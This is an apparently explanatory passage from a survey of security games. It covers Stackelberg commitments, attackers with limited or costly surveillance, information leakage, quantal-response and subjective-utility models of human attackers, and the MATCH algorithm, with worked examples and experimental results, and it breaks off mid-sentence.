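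The defender therefore loses little if the weights leak but can lose a great deal if the day's schedule does. In the earlier game with a rich and a poor target, a leaked schedule would quadruple the attacker's gain. This does not settle whether a defender gains by deliberately revealing or hiding more than the mixture.

The Los Angeles checkpoints and dog patrols meet the condition because each team covers one place. Harbor patrols generally do too. Air marshals do not, because they have to fly whole tours. A marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but he would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the hijackers would have to believe that he would not. Rotating software stacks does not meet the condition either, because each configuration has a fixed set of immunities and the owner has no sensible way to drop just one.

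### Where the two strategies come apart

Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defender, if uncovered | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if covered | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

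Target 1 resembles a decoy, because the defender is happy for the attacker to go there. Let *c* be the probability that the guard covers the first pair. The attacker expects 5 − 3*c* at target 1, 4 − *c* at target 2 and never more than 1 elsewhere. The first two are equal at *c* = 0.5. He is willing to attack target 1 if *c* is at most 0.5, and the defender gets 9.5 when *c* = 0.5. If *c* is higher, he switches to target 2 and she loses at least 2. Her best commitment is therefore to cover each pair with probability 0.5. The attacker will not choose targets 3 and 4, and guarding them only keeps target 1 attractive.

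If the two sides choose at the same time, the defender has no reason to send the guard to targets that nobody attacks. The coverage becomes 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, the attacker goes to target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard were free to skip target 1, the defender could always cover target 2 and cover target 1 two thirds of the time, which would be both her best commitment and a Nash strategy.

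The defender loses much more by wrongly assuming that the attacker isn't watching than by wrongly assuming that he is. If she splits the guard evenly and he attacks target 2 without watching, she gets −2.5 instead of −2. If she always covers the first pair and he is watching, she gets −2 when an even split would have given her 9.5. With these payoffs, the even split is better whenever the chance that he is watching exceeds 1 in 24.

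To find out how common such conflicts are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. They computed the best commitment in each game, then checked whether any attacker strategy would form a Nash equilibrium with it. When the attacker could hit one target and each guard's schedule covered a fixed group of two or three, fewer than 6% of games had no such strategy, and that share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. This is reassuring for air marshals, whose tours are mostly pairs of flights chosen from a long list.

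Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if each guard covered only one. In one example there is one guard, and the attacker hits two of three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −11 | −3 | −3 |
| Attacker, if covered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 3 | 2 | 2 |

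An attack on target 1 is a disaster whether or not the guard is there, so the defender mainly wants to deter it. Her best commitment is to guard target 1 two thirds of the time, just enough to make the other two targets as attractive as target 1. The attacker then hits those two instead, and the defender's expected payoff is −5. If the attacker doesn't observe her strategy, she can't use it to deter him. The guard would reduce her loss by only 1 at target 1 but could reduce it by 3 elsewhere, so in the Nash equilibrium she leaves target 1 unguarded, the attacker always hits it, and her expected payoff is −12.5.

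The proof for single attacks fails here because the attacker hits target 1 with certainty, and rescaling that probability would stop his strategy from being a best response in the zero-sum copy. Lin and colleagues showed that the minimax result still holds for coordinated attacks when the ratio between the two sides' stakes is the same at every target. This condition is demanding, and the example above does not meet it.

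### When the attacker does not break ties in the defender's favor

The argument for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium depends on the defender being able to break the attacker's ties in her favor with a tiny change to her mixed strategy. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is sometimes impossible. The problem is unlikely to be rare, because the best use of scarce guards usually leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

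In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 1 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker then expects 0 at each of the first three targets and −2 at target 4. By assumption he picks target 2, where the defender expects 50. But no mixture can make him strictly prefer target 2. Because the first three targets always have the same coverage, his payoff at target 1 is half his payoff at target 2, and his payoff at target 3 is one and a half times his payoff at target 2. He therefore prefers target 3 when these payoffs are positive and target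 1 when they are negative. With a nearly even split, the defender gets about 0 at either one, instead of the equilibrium payoff of 50.

Guo and colleagues call a target *inducible* if some mixture makes it the attacker's only best response. Their *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium* is the best commitment for a defender who counts only on attacks she can induce. In the example, the guard covers the first three targets with probability 9/14 and target 4 with probability 5/14, which leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1 and 4. Covering the first three slightly more often sends him to target 4, and the defender gets about 8.8. Guo and colleagues compute this equilibrium by testing each target with a linear program, removing those that are not inducible and solving the remaining game as usual. In their trials, this took about as long as computing the strong equilibrium.

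The freedom to skip stops also helps here, because a defender who can skip any target can make it slightly more attractive without touching the others. Guo and colleagues proved that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is then also an inducible one, provided the attacked target has some coverage to remove. The objection therefore has little force at the Los Angeles checkpoints, but more where patrols follow fixed routes. In ten sets of random games with 400 to 800 targets, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than she could guarantee in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14%, a different mixture would have guaranteed her more than the equilibrium mixture did. These games had only 18 to 30 schedules, each covering dozens of targets, so they probably overstate the problem for defenders with more flexible patrols.

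The defender should not stay too close to a tie, even when a small change can break it. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that in almost all games with randomly drawn payoffs, the best commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another equally good response that would hurt the leader. Security games have more structure than random games, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them, but their frequent ties create the same danger. Zero-sum games avoid it because when the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too.

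In the two-by-two game at the start of this section, a leader who plays *a* with probability 0.49 gets 2.49 if the follower picks *d*. Choosing *c* would lower his payoff by only 0.02, but it would cut hers to 0.49. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the leader plan for the response that is worst for her among those that give the follower less than δ below his best payoff. If δ is 0.1, she should play *a* with probability 0.45. Then *c* gives him exactly 0.1 less than *d*, so it is ruled out and she gets 2.45.

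In general, how much the leader loses by adopting this protection depends on how strongly she can steer the follower. Let Δ be the largest margin by which she can make any chosen action, even the hardest to induce, better for him than every other action. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues proved that she loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as long as δ is smaller than Δ. She can achieve this by adding to her original commitment a little of the strategy that most strongly favors the response she wants. Finding the best robust mixture is harder. Their exact method is practical when the follower has few actions, but the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate closely.

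## Attackers who learn the strategy from a limited number of observations

Security games usually assume that the attacker either knows the defender's mixed strategy exactly or knows nothing about it. A real burglar watches the warehouse for a limited number of nights and estimates how often the guard stands at each door. His estimate will be a little wrong, and the error can help or hurt the defender.

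### A fixed number of observations

An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, modeled an attacker who sees a fixed number of draws from the defender's mixed strategy and then attacks the target that looks best. He sees each draw in full, as if he had driven past every entrance to Los Angeles airport and seen which had checkpoints. He attacks days or weeks later, so he can use his observations to estimate the mixed strategy but not to learn the schedule he will face.

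The attacker starts with a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the mixtures the defender might be using. After each observation he updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. An and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, a type of distribution that reduces the updating to counting. Suppose the defender has *N* possible actions and the attacker has seen action *A* *o*ₐ times in τ observations. He then believes that the probability of *A* is

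(α*ₐ* + *o*ₐ + 1) / (Σα + *N* + τ),

where each action has its own number α and Σα is their total. These numbers describe the prior. The attacker behaves as if he had already seen each action α + 1 times before he started watching. If every α is 0, he starts out thinking that all mixtures are equally likely. To estimate a target's coverage probability, he adds up his probabilities for all the actions that guard it.

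An and colleagues found a simple game in which more observations don't help the attacker. A single guard can protect one of two targets, which are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The game is zero-sum and every α is 0. The guard is at target 1 with probability *x*.

After one observation, the attacker believes with probability 2/3 that the guard will be where he saw her, so he attacks the other target. If the guard is at target 1 with probability *x*, he attacks target 2 with probability *x* and finds it open with probability *x*. He attacks target 1 with probability 1 − *x* and finds it open with probability 1 − *x*. His average gain is therefore 0.99*x*² + (1 − *x*)². The defender minimizes this by setting *x* to about 0.503, which gives her an expected payoff of −0.497. Her expected payoff against a fully informed attacker would be the same.

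With two observations there are three cases:

| What the attacker sees | Probability | His choice | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 twice | *x*² | Target 2 | 0.99*x* |
| Guard once at each | 2*x*(1 − *x*) | Target 1 | 1 − *x* |
| Guard at target 2 twice | (1 − *x*)² | Target 1 | 1 − *x* |

In the middle case both targets look equally well guarded, so he picks target 1 because it is worth slightly more. The defender can anticipate this and guard target 1 more often. Her best *x* is now about 0.61, and her expected payoff rises to about −0.469. Nearly half the time, the attacker sees the guard once at each target and goes to target 1, which is unguarded only 39% of the time. A third observation would return her payoff to −0.497, because an odd number of sightings can't split evenly.

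The extra observation hurts the attacker because his prior treats every mixture as equally likely, while the defender chose hers knowing how he would interpret the evidence. An attacker who considered her reasons would suspect that an even split of sightings understates how often she guards target 1. Her choice is also risky, because if she sets *x* at 0.61 and he has watched long enough to learn the mixture, he attacks target 2 and she loses 0.60.

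More observations can reduce the number of targets worth guarding. In another example, two targets are worth 1.3 each and a third is worth 1. An attacker who makes two observations and sees the guard once at each higher-value target will attack the third, so the defender guards it about 16% of the time. With three observations, the attacker always finds one of the higher-value targets more attractive than the third, so the defender can leave the third unguarded.

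An and colleagues used random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs from −100 to 100 to compare a mixture tailored to the attacker's number of observations with the standard mixture, which assumes he is fully informed. Against an attacker with five observations, the defender's average payoff was 35.9 lower with the standard mixture than with the tailored one. It was only 1.9 lower if she planned for six observations and 4.7 lower if she planned for four, so a slight overestimate did less harm than a slight underestimate. A serious underestimate was worse than assuming full information. When he made ten observations and she planned for one, she lost 41.0, compared with 26.2 under the standard mixture.

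These gains depend heavily on the prior. By default, the attacker in these tests began with a belief in uniform coverage, weighted as heavily as 55 observations, and then made at most ten real ones, so he learned very little. The defender also knew exactly what his mistaken belief was. When the attacker's prior was based on the equilibrium of a zero-sum version of the game, the tailored mixture still did better, but by a smaller margin.

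### When each observation has a cost

Watching an airport takes time and risks arrest, so attackers choose how long to watch. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013), each observation lowers the attacker's payoff by λ, and after each one he decides whether to attack or keep watching. The game ends with his first attack, so he cannot learn from failed attempts.

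Let *o* be the record of what he has seen so far. Let *W*(*o*) be what he expects from attacking now, minus the cost of the observations already made, and let *V*(*o*) be the most he can expect if he decides well from here on. Then

*V*(*o*) = max { *W*(*o*), Σ*ₐ* Pr(*A* | *o*) *V*(*o* plus one sighting of *A*) }.

The sum is the value of watching once more, averaged over what he might see. He keeps watching only if it exceeds *W*(*o*).

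A computer can solve this by working backward from the last point at which another observation could be worthwhile. Such a point exists because each new observation changes the attacker's beliefs less than the one before, while its cost, λ, stays the same. Let *M* be the largest difference that a guard makes to his payoff at any target. An, Brown and colleagues proved that he attacks at once if he has made more than *M*/λ − Σα − *N* − 1 observations. If *M* is 20, λ is 0.4, every α is 0 and the defender has five actions (*N* = 5), he makes at most 45 observations.

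The attacker's plan depends on his prior and on what he sees, but not on the true mixture, which he doesn't know. A defender who knows his prior can therefore work out his plan first and then choose the mixture that does best against it. In random games, this earned her more than assuming a fixed number of observations or full information, even when she overestimated λ by up to 0.2. However, the simulated attacker followed the model exactly, so the comparison measures her gain if the model is right.

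### Why planning for a fully informed attacker is often good enough

A defender rarely knows an attacker's prior or how long he has watched. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, asked how much she loses by ignoring the matter and using the standard mixture. Their attacker has no prior and takes the frequencies he has seen at face value. Let *k* be his number of observations, *m* the number of guards and *d* the largest number of targets that one guard can cover at once. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, they proved that in any zero-sum security game the standard mixture earns at most

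2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1)

less than the best mixture against that attacker. For large *k* this is on the order of √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*). The total number of targets does not appear, which matters for air marshals, who are few compared with the number of flights.

In a zero-sum game, the standard mixture is the minimax strategy. It guarantees the defender a payoff of at least *v* whichever target the attacker picks, so the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender. The rest of the proof shows that a tailored mixture cannot get much more than *v*.

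Suppose the attacker underestimates the coverage of the target he attacks by at most ε. If his estimate were the true mixture, his choice would be a best response to it, and the defender would get at most *v*, because no mixture does better against a best response. The target's real coverage is at most ε higher than his estimate. Since payoffs span a range of 2, the extra coverage adds at most 2ε to the defender's payoff, so she gets at most *v* + 2ε.

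Blum and colleagues then set ε to √(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) and bound the chance of an error larger than ε. For a single target, this chance is at most 1/(*mdk* + 1)². They only have to consider the *mdk* + 1 most valuable targets, because each draw covers at most *md* targets. After *k* draws, at least one of these has been unguarded in every draw, and the attacker prefers it to any less valuable target. The chance of an error larger than ε at one or more of the *mdk* + 1 targets is therefore at most 1/(*mdk* + 1). Such an error could raise the defender's payoff by at most 2, which accounts for the last term of the bound.

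With one guard who covers one target, the guarantee is as follows:

| Observations | Most the defender can lose by using the standard mixture |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 |

A loss of 0.45 is more than a fifth of the whole payoff range, and collecting 10,000 daily observations would take 27 years. The theorem alone therefore guarantees little against an attacker who watches for three months. The actual loss may be much smaller. In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.99, it was only 0.028 after two observations. The worst games that Blum and colleagues constructed for a single guard give a loss of about 0.16/√*k*, or 0.016 after 100 observations, which is far below the theorem's bound.

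The loss can be large when the guards cover many targets and the attacker sees few draws. Suppose he sees three draws, and ten guards each cover one of a very large number of equally valuable targets. The standard mixture spreads the guards so thinly that they almost never catch him. A tailored mixture can cover just twenty targets, each half the time, and arrange the draws so that any three leave at least one of the twenty unguarded in all three. If the attacker breaks ties toward these twenty, he goes to a target where he has never seen a guard and meets one half the time.

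### Why the guarantee fails when the game is not zero-sum

Blum and colleagues use a small example to show that their theorem depends on the zero-sum assumption. In the example, one guard protects two targets, and any other targets are worthless to both sides.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 1 | 0 |
| Defender, if uncovered | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker, if covered | 0 | 0 |
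| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 1 |

The standard solution splits the guard's time evenly between the targets. The attacker is then indifferent between them, the model assumes that he picks target 1, and the defender expects a payoff of 0.5. But if he makes an odd number of observations, he will have seen the guard more often at one target. Half the time that is target 1, so he attacks target 2 and the defender expects −0.5. Her average payoff is therefore 0, however long he watches. She can fix this by guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time. Given enough observations, he will almost certainly notice and attack target 1, and she gets nearly 0.5.

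Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that this problem occurs in every game where the leader has two actions, her best commitment is a mixture, and her payoff drops suddenly if the follower's estimate is off in the wrong direction. Her loss in these games does not shrink to zero as the number of observations grows. Bulinski and colleagues found the same weakness at the ties created by optimal mixtures, but here ordinary sampling error is enough to trigger it.

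In general, the leader can remedy this by moving her mixture slightly away from the tie, far enough that the follower's estimate will probably stay on the right side of it. She can move closer as observations accumulate, and her loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Muthukumar and Sahai also proved that no mixture can beat the standard Stackelberg payoff by more than an amount that shrinks at the same rate. A defender therefore has little to gain from confusing an attacker who has watched for a long time.

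This partly reconciles the two bodies of work. The random games in which tailored mixtures did well were mostly not zero-sum, and in such games the standard mixture leaves the attacker's best options tied. Zero-sum games are common in practice, however. Blum and colleagues point out that the Coast Guard's PROTECT and the Los Angeles Metro's TRUSTS both use zero-sum payoffs. In games that are not zero-sum, moving slightly away from the tie requires much less knowledge of the attacker than fully modeling his beliefs.

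### When the defender does not know whether anyone is watching

A defender may also be unsure whether the attacker has watched at all. In a model by Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker learns the defender's mixture exactly with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. The defender chooses her mixture without knowing which case she is in. The model is the Stackelberg game at *p* = 1 and in effect a simultaneous-move game at *p* = 0. If her Stackelberg mixture is also a Nash strategy, as it is for the Los Angeles checkpoints, it remains an equilibrium choice for every *p*, so she doesn't need to estimate *p*.

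In other games the answer can be strange. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

If the follower sees the leader's mixture, the leader should play "up" with probability 8/9. The follower then picks "far left", and the leader gets about 9.1. Playing "down" with probability 8/9 works equally well, because the follower then picks "far right".

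When *p* is 0.99, if the leader always used the first mixture, a follower who saw nothing would still expect it and choose "far left". She would then do better by switching to the reverse mixture, which earns the same when he sees it and more when he doesn't. The only equilibrium is for her to choose between the two mixtures with equal probability. A follower who is watching learns which mixture she chose, while to one who isn't, "up" and "down" are equally likely. If she instead used a single even mixture of "up" and "down", a watching follower would choose "left" or "right" and she would get only 0.5.

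Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr compute such equilibria iteratively. They start with a few mixtures, solve the game restricted to those, and add the leader's best new mixture, repeating until no new mixture improves her payoff. In random games with 15 actions per side, the method needed only a few rounds, and the leader rarely had to randomize over mixtures. The main practical difficulty is choosing *p*, although in some families of games the same mixture stays optimal over a wide range of *p*.

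### Seeing the current draw

Randomizing stops working if the attacker can see the current draw. In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.99, the minimax mixture holds an attacker to an average gain of 0.497, however many past draws he has seen. If he can see where the guard is, he always succeeds by attacking the other target, and his average gain rises to about 0.995. Seeing the draw helps an attacker most when protection is otherwise good. If ten guards covered 90 of every 100 targets on each draw, an attacker who knew only the mixture would fail nine times in ten, but seeing the draw would let him succeed every time.

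Slow attacks limit the damage, because the guards may move before the attacker has finished. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) models a patroller who travels between sites and an attacker who chooses when to strike and for how long. In one version of such games, the attacker waits at a site and strikes as soon as the patroller leaves. The patroller then needs a route that makes her return either quick or hard to predict.

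Sometimes only part of the defender's random draw leaks, for example when an attacker can see one terminal from the parking lot. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets. The defender gets 1 for a covered attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 for an uncovered one. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without leaks, she covers each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3, and her expected payoff is 0.

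If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, her payoff depends on how she combines the assignments:

| Pairs of targets guarded | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 with probability 2/3; 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | −1.33 |
| The same coverage, spread over all six pairs | −0.89 |
| 1 and 2 with probability 5/9; 1 and 3, or 1 and 4, with probability 2/9 each | −0.33 |

In the first row, an attacker who observes target 1 once learns the entire schedule. Spreading the same coverage over more pairs makes that observation less informative. The best mixture also changes the coverage so that it always guards target 1, and the attacker therefore learns nothing by observing it.

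Coverage probabilities are therefore no longer enough to describe a good strategy, because the defender also has to control how the protection of one target correlates with that of another. She can't remove the correlation completely. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) proves that watching any target with uncertain protection reveals something about the others. With a fixed number of guards, placing one at a target leaves fewer for the rest.

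Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in computing the best mixture under leakage is NP-hard, even with interchangeable guards. They also improved the usual method with little extra computation. The usual method draws a schedule from a line of coverage probabilities and uses only a few different assignments. If the defender shuffles the order of the targets before every draw, each target keeps its coverage probability, but the number of possible assignments becomes enormous. In simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, shuffling did almost as well as the optimal method when any target might leak. Even the optimal method only roughly halved the loss that leakage caused under the usual method.

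## Attackers who do not choose optimally

An attacker who knows the defender's mixed strategy exactly can still choose badly. He may misjudge a risk, follow a rule of thumb or compare only some of the targets. In a zero-sum game his mistakes can only help the defender, but in other games they can hurt her, because she may have left a target open on the assumption that he would never attack it.

In the earlier example, a defender guards three targets worth 3, 1 and 0.5 to an attacker who finds them unguarded. Suppose she loses what the attacker gains at the first two but loses 10 at the third, which holds family papers that a thief could hardly sell. Her best commitment against a perfect optimizer is still to guard the first target 75% of the time, the second 25% and the papers never, and she loses 0.75 on average. A thief who mistakenly takes the papers gets 0.5, only 0.25 less than he could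 have expected elsewhere, but the defender loses 10.

### Quantal response

*Quantal response* is a model in which an attacker chooses better options more often but not always, so that cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought it into game theory in 1995. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at target *i*, he attacks that target with probability

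*q*ᵢ = exp(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λ*U*ₖ).

The rationality parameter λ measures how closely he follows his expected payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows his choice approaches a best response. If the defender uses the 75% and 25% mixture, the formula gives:

| λ | Attacks on the rich target | Attacks on the poor target | Attacks on the papers | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
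| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.83 |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 3.34 |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 1.11 |

A defender who knew that λ was 1 would stop guarding the poor target. She would guard the rich one about 44% of the time and the papers about 56%, which would cut her average loss from 3.34 to 1.85. But if the attacker were a perfect optimizer, he would go to the rich target and she would lose 1.68 instead of 0.75. She therefore needs evidence about how attackers choose. She also can't copy λ from one game to another without checking the units, because doubling every payoff halves the λ that describes the same behavior.

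### Experiments with human attackers

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues extended their 2011 study. They built an online game modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player picks one gate to open. The player sees every gate's coverage probability, reward and penalty, and each point is worth one cent.

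One of the models they tested was prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. It holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, treating a probability *p* as if it were

π(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With a typical γ of 0.64, a 5% chance counts as about 12% and a 90% chance as about 74%. Losses also count for more than twice as much as equal gains. The attacker picks the target *i* with the highest π(*c*ᵢ)*V*(*P*ᵢ) + π(1 − *c*ᵢ)*V*(*R*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is the target's coverage, *R*ᵢ is the reward for a successful attack, *P*ᵢ is the penalty (a negative number) for a failed one, and *V* converts points into felt value.

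Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the choices of 80 players and got 0.55, while older data gave 0.76. They then computed a defender mixture from each model for seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 new players attacked each mixture. With either value of λ, the quantal response mixture usually earned the defender more than its rivals:

| Rival method | What it assumes about the attacker | Payoff sets, out of 7, where quantal response did better (10% significance level) |
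|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | He picks the best target for himself | 6 |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | He picks the target with the highest felt value | 7 |
| COBRA | He picks any target within a fixed margin of his best | 5 |
| Maximin | He picks the worst target for the defender | 7 |

DOBSS and prospect theory predict a single target, and the defender can lose heavily if the attacker chooses another. COBRA optimizes the defense against the worst of the attacker's choices that fall within a set margin of the best one, much like the robust equilibrium of Gan and colleagues, but it ignores choices outside that margin. In one game, a target offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10, so the COBRA strategy guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time it was unguarded. Maximin protects against such attacks but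 wastes guards on targets that few people choose.

On new data, the target that quantal response rated most likely was wrong for about two thirds of players, the same as for DOBSS. Quantal response was better at predicting how the group's choices would spread across the gates, which is what a defender facing many possible attackers needs.

### Capping the harm from mistakes

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), doubted that security agencies would ever have enough data to fit λ. Their algorithm, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake. Suppose his best target is worth *U*\* to him and gives her *D*\*. For every other target *i* that is not always guarded, MATCH requires

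*D*\* − *D*ᵢ ≤ β(*U*\* − *U*ᵢ),

where *D*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are the two sides' expected payoffs there. With β = 1, a mistake can't cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and β = 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin.

In the example with the family papers, the 75% and 25% mixture fails this test badly, since a mistake that costs the thief 0.25 costs the defender an extra 9.25. With β = 1, MATCH guards the rich target about 36% of the time and the papers about 64%. The defender's average losses are then:

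| Mixture designed for | Perfect optimizer | Attacker with λ = 1 | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect optimizer | 0.75 | 3.34 | 3.83 |
| An attacker with λ = 1 | 1.68 | 1.85 | 2.36 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 2.18 |

MATCH does almost as well against the λ = 1 attacker as the mixture designed for that attacker, even though it doesn't use λ. In exchange, it gives up some performance against an attacker who optimizes perfectly.

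Pita and colleagues tested the two approaches on 363 people, who played 8,823 games with the same eight gates. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6. Players' choices differed significantly from the quantal response prediction in 83 of the 100. When the researchers refitted λ separately for 15 of the games, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one setting may be useless in another. Even against quantal response with the refitted values, MATCH won 8 of these games and lost none. But the researchers had picked all 15 from games that MATCH had already won, so this second result is weak evidence about games in general.

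### Subjective utility

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that the random choice in quantal response was sound and that the mistake was to base it on expected payoffs. Computing an expected payoff means multiplying probabilities by stakes, and people may just add up a target's good and bad points. Their model, *subjective-utility quantal response*, gives each target the score

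*S*ᵢ = *w*₁*c*ᵢ + *w*₂*R*ᵢ + *w*₃*P*ᵢ

and makes the probability of an attack proportional to exp(*S*ᵢ). They learned the weights from 33 people who played ten games, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten more percentage points of coverage therefore put attackers off as much as taking 2.7 points from a reward, whatever the stakes at that target. An expected-payoff maximizer would not behave like this, since coverage matters more to him where there is more to win or lose.

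On 100 sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51%, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. That still leaves about half the games in which the model was wrong, but it was accurate enough to change the contest with MATCH. In total, 547 people played 11,102 games for the study. The table compares both behavioral models with MATCH, counting only significant differences as wins:

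| Behavioral model | Players and game | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response (2012 study) | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Subjective utility | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Subjective utility | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, old weights | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
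| Subjective utility, new weights | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. The subjective-utility mixture earned more than DOBSS against them in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19, even though its weights came from online workers. Its lead over MATCH was much smaller, and the small sample makes it hard to conclude more.

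Nguyen and colleagues also improved MATCH by giving it the subjective-utility score and using the behavioral model to choose β. The improved version did worse than the full behavioral model in five games and better in three, with no clear difference in the other 14. The two approaches were fairly similar by then, because the improved MATCH also relied on a model of the attacker. A defender with data on similar attackers should probably use it, and one without data has good reason to use the original MATCH. Neither group's experiments included criminals, who may take more care than someone playing for cents, or may feign a pattern to mislead a defender who is learning from them.

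The later paper *Monotonic Maximin* drops quantal response's exponential formula and assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one. In computational tests, its method was more robust than MATCH or quantal response against such attackers. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) use quantal response to protect the defender against errors in her model of the attacker. In 144 cyber-deception scenarios where that model was wrong, planning for quantal response earned her 46% to 175% more than planning for a perfect optimizer.

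### Thieves and poachers

*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) studies criminals such as pickpockets on a metro line, who decide where to go next many times a day, often on impulse. In its experiment, 167 people played a game in which they collected stars from six stations that two officers patrolled. Players knew how often an officer was at each station but saw one only if they met him. Subjective-utility models, which here also included travel distance and how well connected a station was, again predicted people's moves better than ordinary quantal response, though only modestly. The best had a typical error of 0.164 in predicting the share of players who made each move, compared with 0.187 for quantal response and 0.196 for perfect rationality.

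Prospect theory's weighting function improved the predictions, but its shape was reversed. Players treated the chance of meeting an officer as smaller than it was when it was below about 13%, and as larger when it was above that. If real thieves do the same, light coverage deters them less than prospect theory predicts. Players lost nothing when they met an officer, though, and a risk of arrest might change how people weigh small chances.

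Researchers have usually fitted records of real poaching with linear models or Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating smooth patterns. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, which can represent much more complicated behavior than a single λ can. Its method plans patrols that allow for errors in the learned model, and it performed well on synthetic and real poaching data. But past records cannot show how poachers would react to the new patrols.

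### Computing the defender's mixture

A defender facing a perfect optimizer can solve one linear program for each target. Quantal response makes her problem harder, because extra coverage at one target changes the probability of attack at all the others. Her average payoff is a ratio, *N*(*c*)/*Z*(*c*), whose numerator and denominator both contain exponentials of the coverage. This ratio is non-convex and can have several peaks, so a search that makes small improvements may stop at a low one. Yang and colleagues ran such a search from 300 random starting points and kept the best result, which may not be the true optimum.

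Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, found a way around this. Their algorithm GOSAQ guesses a payoff *r* and asks whether any mixture can achieve it. Since *Z* is always positive, the answer is yes exactly when some coverage makes *rZ*(*c*) − *N*(*c*) zero or less. To find out, the algorithm minimizes this expression after replacing each *c*ᵢ with

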